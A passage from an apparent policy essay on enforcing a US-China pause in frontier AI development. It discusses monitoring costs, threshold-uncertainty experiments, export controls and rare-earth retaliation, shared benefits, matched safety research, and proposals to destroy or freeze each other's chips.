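- If the follower has as many chips as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost.

The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, which it may not be. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all that matters is who builds that AI first, a follower gains little by cheating. The model's result depends on a temporary lead having value in itself, for instance because a state could use it to attack its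 rival's systems.

At the minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating, a secret project would still succeed 68% of the time. States comply only because the average payoff from cheating is no better than that from complying. A leader who misjudged the odds, or who cared more about winning than the model assumes, might cheat anyway. Cutting the success rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, far more than either country in the example would pay for. The 27 × *m* covers only money and effort, not the risk that inspectors learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

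When Gan replaces the invented chances of catastrophe with those from the simulation, where racing ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race. Its threat to restart is not credible, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable, and monitoring becomes too expensive about four months later. Extreme danger may therefore make an agreement both more valuable and harder to enforce.

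If states keep adding chips during a pause, each will probably have less time to respond to cheating as the pause goes on, and inspections that were good enough at the start will probably become inadequate. The parties could agree on a detection standard that tightens every few months, or stop adding chips.

### When nobody knows where the danger lies

Enforcement would matter less if both states were sure that crossing a particular line would ruin them, because neither would want to cross it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how much depends on knowing where the line is. They put students in groups of ten and gave each student ten chips worth 10 cents and ten worth €1. Students could keep their chips or contribute them, and every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group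 contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. The students could propose a target and make pledges first, but these were not binding.

If everyone contributes 15 chips, each student gives up €6 and avoids losing €15. Nobody then has a reason to hold one chip back, since saving €1 would lose them €15. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, made little difference. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed.

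In that range, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The chip costs €1 but is worth only 20 cents to the student who gives it, 15 cents from the lower risk and the 5 cents that every chip pays. It is worth €2 to the group as a whole, but each student does better by leaving the expense to the others, so the group fails.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg then varied the uncertainty about the threshold. By the same arithmetic, giving a €1 chip pays off for the student only if the range of possible thresholds is less than about 16 chips wide. Groups with a narrower range than this often avoided the loss, while groups with a wider range almost always suffered it. Research that cut the range from 100 chips to 50 would not have helped, because 50 is still well above 16.

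This is discouraging for AI, where forecasters disagree about the dangerous level by far more than the equivalent of 16 chips. A precise trigger in a treaty does not solve the problem, because two governments can agree on a score of 160 and still know that nothing in particular happens at 161. The students, too, could agree on a target and then fall short of it. The finding about the size of the loss is mildly encouraging, however, since it suggests that governments could cooperate while disagreeing about how bad a disaster would be.

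States differ from the students in ways that make restraint both easier and harder. Two countries have less reason than ten students to leave the work to others, because each bears half of any shared loss. They can also inspect and punish each other, which the students could not. But a state might hope to win the race by crossing the threshold, while the students had nothing to gain by crossing it. One state could also cross it alone, however much the other held back. The experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about the danger weakens restraint, but they provide little evidence on whether two governments with inspectors could offset that effect.

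### What the leader and the follower each stand to gain

Gan's main example gives both countries the same payoffs. In practice, the United States and China would face different temptations.

A follower that cheats might end its disadvantage for good, but if the leader notices in time, the follower is back in a race it was losing. The threat to restart is therefore a real punishment for the follower. It is a weaker one for the leader, which would still have its original lead and whatever it added in secret if the follower noticed and restarted. Suppose *G* is 9 for both states, but *L* is 6 for the follower and only 2 for the leader. To deter cheating, the leader would have to catch 60% of the follower's attempts, while the follower would have to catch 82% of the leader's.

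The leader could also hide more computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that American computing power in 2027 will be about six times what Chinese companies can use if Washington does not tighten its controls. If inspectors missed 1.5% of the chips in each country, the hidden American chips would equal about 9% of China's total computing power.

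American discussion of cheating focuses on secret Chinese data centres, and the AI Futures Project modelled one beneath a hydroelectric power station. Kokotajlo replies that anyone who thinks a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the large American companies to get there in months without an agreement. This is a good argument for wanting an agreement, but it doesn't make one easier to enforce. Beijing would worry more about a leading American company that has just built an automated researcher and needs only a few more weeks.

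The two states also want different terms. In Gan's model, if the leader could expect 55% of the control over the future in an open race instead of half, the follower would have less to lose by breaking the agreement, and cooperation would end at month 10.8. If the leader's share were 45%, cooperation would last until month 25.7. More generous terms for the follower make the agreement last longer, but they also make it harder for the leader to sign. Plan A would give China access to American research and time to catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Washington is most likely to refuse these concessions. Beijing, however, would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Friedman adds that monitoring can detect violations but doesn't give a state a reason to comply as power shifts.

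### Trade pressure

One way to give China such a reason is to make the alternative worse. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

America's strongest leverage over Chinese AI is its control of advanced chips. Rhodium Group estimates that stopping China from smuggling American chips or renting them abroad, and withdrawing licences for Nvidia's H200, would double America's 2027 lead over China in computing power from six times to twelve. By 2030 the lead might be seventeen times or only five, depending on how many chips China could make for itself. In the basic condition, a threat to widen the lead raises *L* for China, provided that the United States would hold back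 while China complied. Controls that Washington has already imposed, and would keep whatever China did, add nothing to the threat.

Export controls do help the leader in another way, by slowing any secret Chinese project. The effect is modest in Gan's model, where a 10% cut in the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. A 10% cut in diffusion adds about the same. Better security at American laboratories might therefore delay China as much as tighter export controls, and would give it less to retaliate against.

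The main objection is that China could retaliate. China controls about 70% of the world's supply of rare earth minerals, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, and restricted their export in 2025. In October 2025, a truce suspended a package of Chinese rare-earth controls and an American export rule for a year (ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026)). In late November 2026, after Washington tightened its chip rules again, Beijing extended a pause on its curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony but kept the option of retaliating (The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026)).

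This has already made American policy less steady. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) blamed fear of trade disruption for a deal that let China buy better chips. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a January 2026 rule replaced a presumption of denial for H200 sales with case-by-case approval. By November, the government was tightening controls again. Rhodium Group expects a muddled mix of loosening and tightening. A threat that changes with trade talks is a poor deterrent, because Beijing can reasonably bet that Washington will drop it.

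Using pressure may also weaken it over time. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues that scarcity leads China to invest more in its own chips, which leaves the United States with less to withhold later. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants to keep safety talks entirely separate from the economic contest because Beijing already suspects the talks are a new form of containment.

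Thorbecke's advice is sound for the opening talks, when the aim is only to learn what the other side fears, but it is harder to follow once there are obligations to enforce. China's minerals could even be useful then, because they give the follower a punishment that hurts the leader. If a secret American advance would lead China to cut off the United States' supply of rare earths, the leader's *L* would no longer depend on how fast China could restart. Both levers would work best if the agreement specified when a state could use them, so that neither government mistook a penalty for an ordinary trade dispute.

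### Shared benefits

Rewards can deter cheating, as threats can. Suppose that *G* is 9 and *L* is 6 for the follower. If the leader also supplies it with benefits worth 3, which stop if it is caught cheating, *L* rises to 9 and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 60% to 50%.

Scher and Thiergart describe a case where China would have an especially strong claim to such benefits. An American company automates nearly all remote work while the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war, and the two governments agree to a slowdown that applies mostly to the United States and that China monitors. Scher and Thiergart suggest China might also get the previous generation of American models, or a direct share of the economic gains.

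Some benefits make cheating easier. Handing over a model, for example, gives the follower a better starting point for a secret project and shortens the leader's response window. A gift that the leader cannot take back also adds nothing to *L*. It would be safer to offer things that the leader can stop supplying, such as use of a model through a company's servers or rented time on American chips. Rhodium Group's more conciliatory scenario includes such rentals, with Chinese companies using American AI chips through large US cloud providers. In that scenario, the gap in computing power would shrink to between three and five times by 2030. Beijing would immediately see the drawback, which is that Washington could shut down an industry that runs on rented American chips.

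Shared benefits do little to restrain the leader, which is the one paying for them. If it cheats and gets caught, it saves money.

### Matched safety research

Both states gain from a commitment to equal safety research. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the chance of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, or by about a third. Gan then applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk assumed in the game. This makes complying more valuable and cheating less tempting, which produces the extra six and a half months. The gain would remain even if checking the safety work made monitoring up to 27% more expensive.

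The harder problem is telling safety research from forbidden research. Kokotajlo worries that a company could disguise dangerous training as harmless alignment research, and that a few visiting auditors might not see the difference. Cheating is easier to hide under an agreement that requires every laboratory to keep its researchers and chips working on safety than under one that allows the chips only to serve customers. Plan A's publication rule would probably catch more violations, because rival companies, which have a strong incentive to look for them, could read the logs of research data centres in real time. As a compromise that would expose fewer of the leader's secrets, the parties could do the safety research in a few shared data centres, staffed by both sides, and use all their other chips only to serve customers.

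The benefit also depends on how large governments believe the risk of catastrophe is, since a leader who thinks it is negligible sees little benefit in reducing it by a third.

### Threatening to destroy each other's chips

The most drastic remedy is Plan A's *mutually assured compute destruction*, in which each country could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. Kokotajlo describes two ways to arrange this. Chips could need a regular code from the rival country to keep working, or each country could build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the agreement failed, both sides would lose the chips they had added and return to roughly where they started.

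This directly addresses Gan's problem, because new chips shorten the response window. It would also give the follower a strong punishment to use against the leader, which has more to lose. Kokotajlo wants it to be very expensive to use, so that no country would use it in a dispute over a tariff.

This economic damage also makes the threat doubtful, because a country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own in return. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, pointed out that nuclear deterrence suffers less from this weakness, since a country under nuclear attack has much less reason to hold back. The threat would become less believable as the economy came to depend more on AI, and it would be weakest after many years of a successful agreement. Kokotajlo accepted that a future American president might resume the race with a plausible safety argument, and that other countries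 might be too frightened of the damage to respond. Even then, Kokotajlo thought, the world would have gained several years and a better understanding of the risks.

Friedman raises the opposite danger, that someone would use it too soon. Nuclear forces are stable partly because enough missiles would survive a first strike to retaliate. Data centres in Mongolia would not survive a first strike, so in a crisis, even one caused by a false alarm, each side might strike first or seize what it could. Friedman also objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although both have interests of their own. Kokotajlo expects that some countries would volunteer in return for money or influence, but concedes that bargaining over who may destroy what could make the whole arrangement fail.

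Requiring codes to keep chips running would be less provocative than keeping the chips on foreign soil, because a government that stopped sending codes by mistake could start again, as long as the chips only shut down. The threat would be less final, but a frightened leader might actually carry it out. Neither method would affect hidden chips, but a state that used them would risk losing the use of all its declared ones.

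### Stopping the growth in chips

The researcher Tom Davidson has suggested that countries avoid this problem by no longer building data centres, while still letting AI improve through better methods. If the deal failed, nobody would then have a large stock of chips ready for a sudden race. Kokotajlo called this a reasonable alternative, but he prefers to restrict methods and let the stock of chips grow. His reasons are that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that a large stock of chips might be needed to run AI in a safer but less efficient way, perhaps at ten times the cost.

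For a pause of a year or two, freezing both may be simplest. Without new chips, the response window in Gan's model would not shrink, and the temptation to stockpile would disappear. Inspectors already have to track new chips from the factory, so they could hold them in storage until the pause ended, but companies would then be waiting to install them all at once. Stopping production would be better, though very expensive for the chip industry and for customers who want more AI.

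The follower would object most. A freeze that began in 2027 would preserve an American advantage of about six to one, and China would probably ask to keep adding chips until it had narrowed the gap. Granting this would make the terms fairer, but the window would start shrinking again, because a follower with more chips needs less time to catch up.
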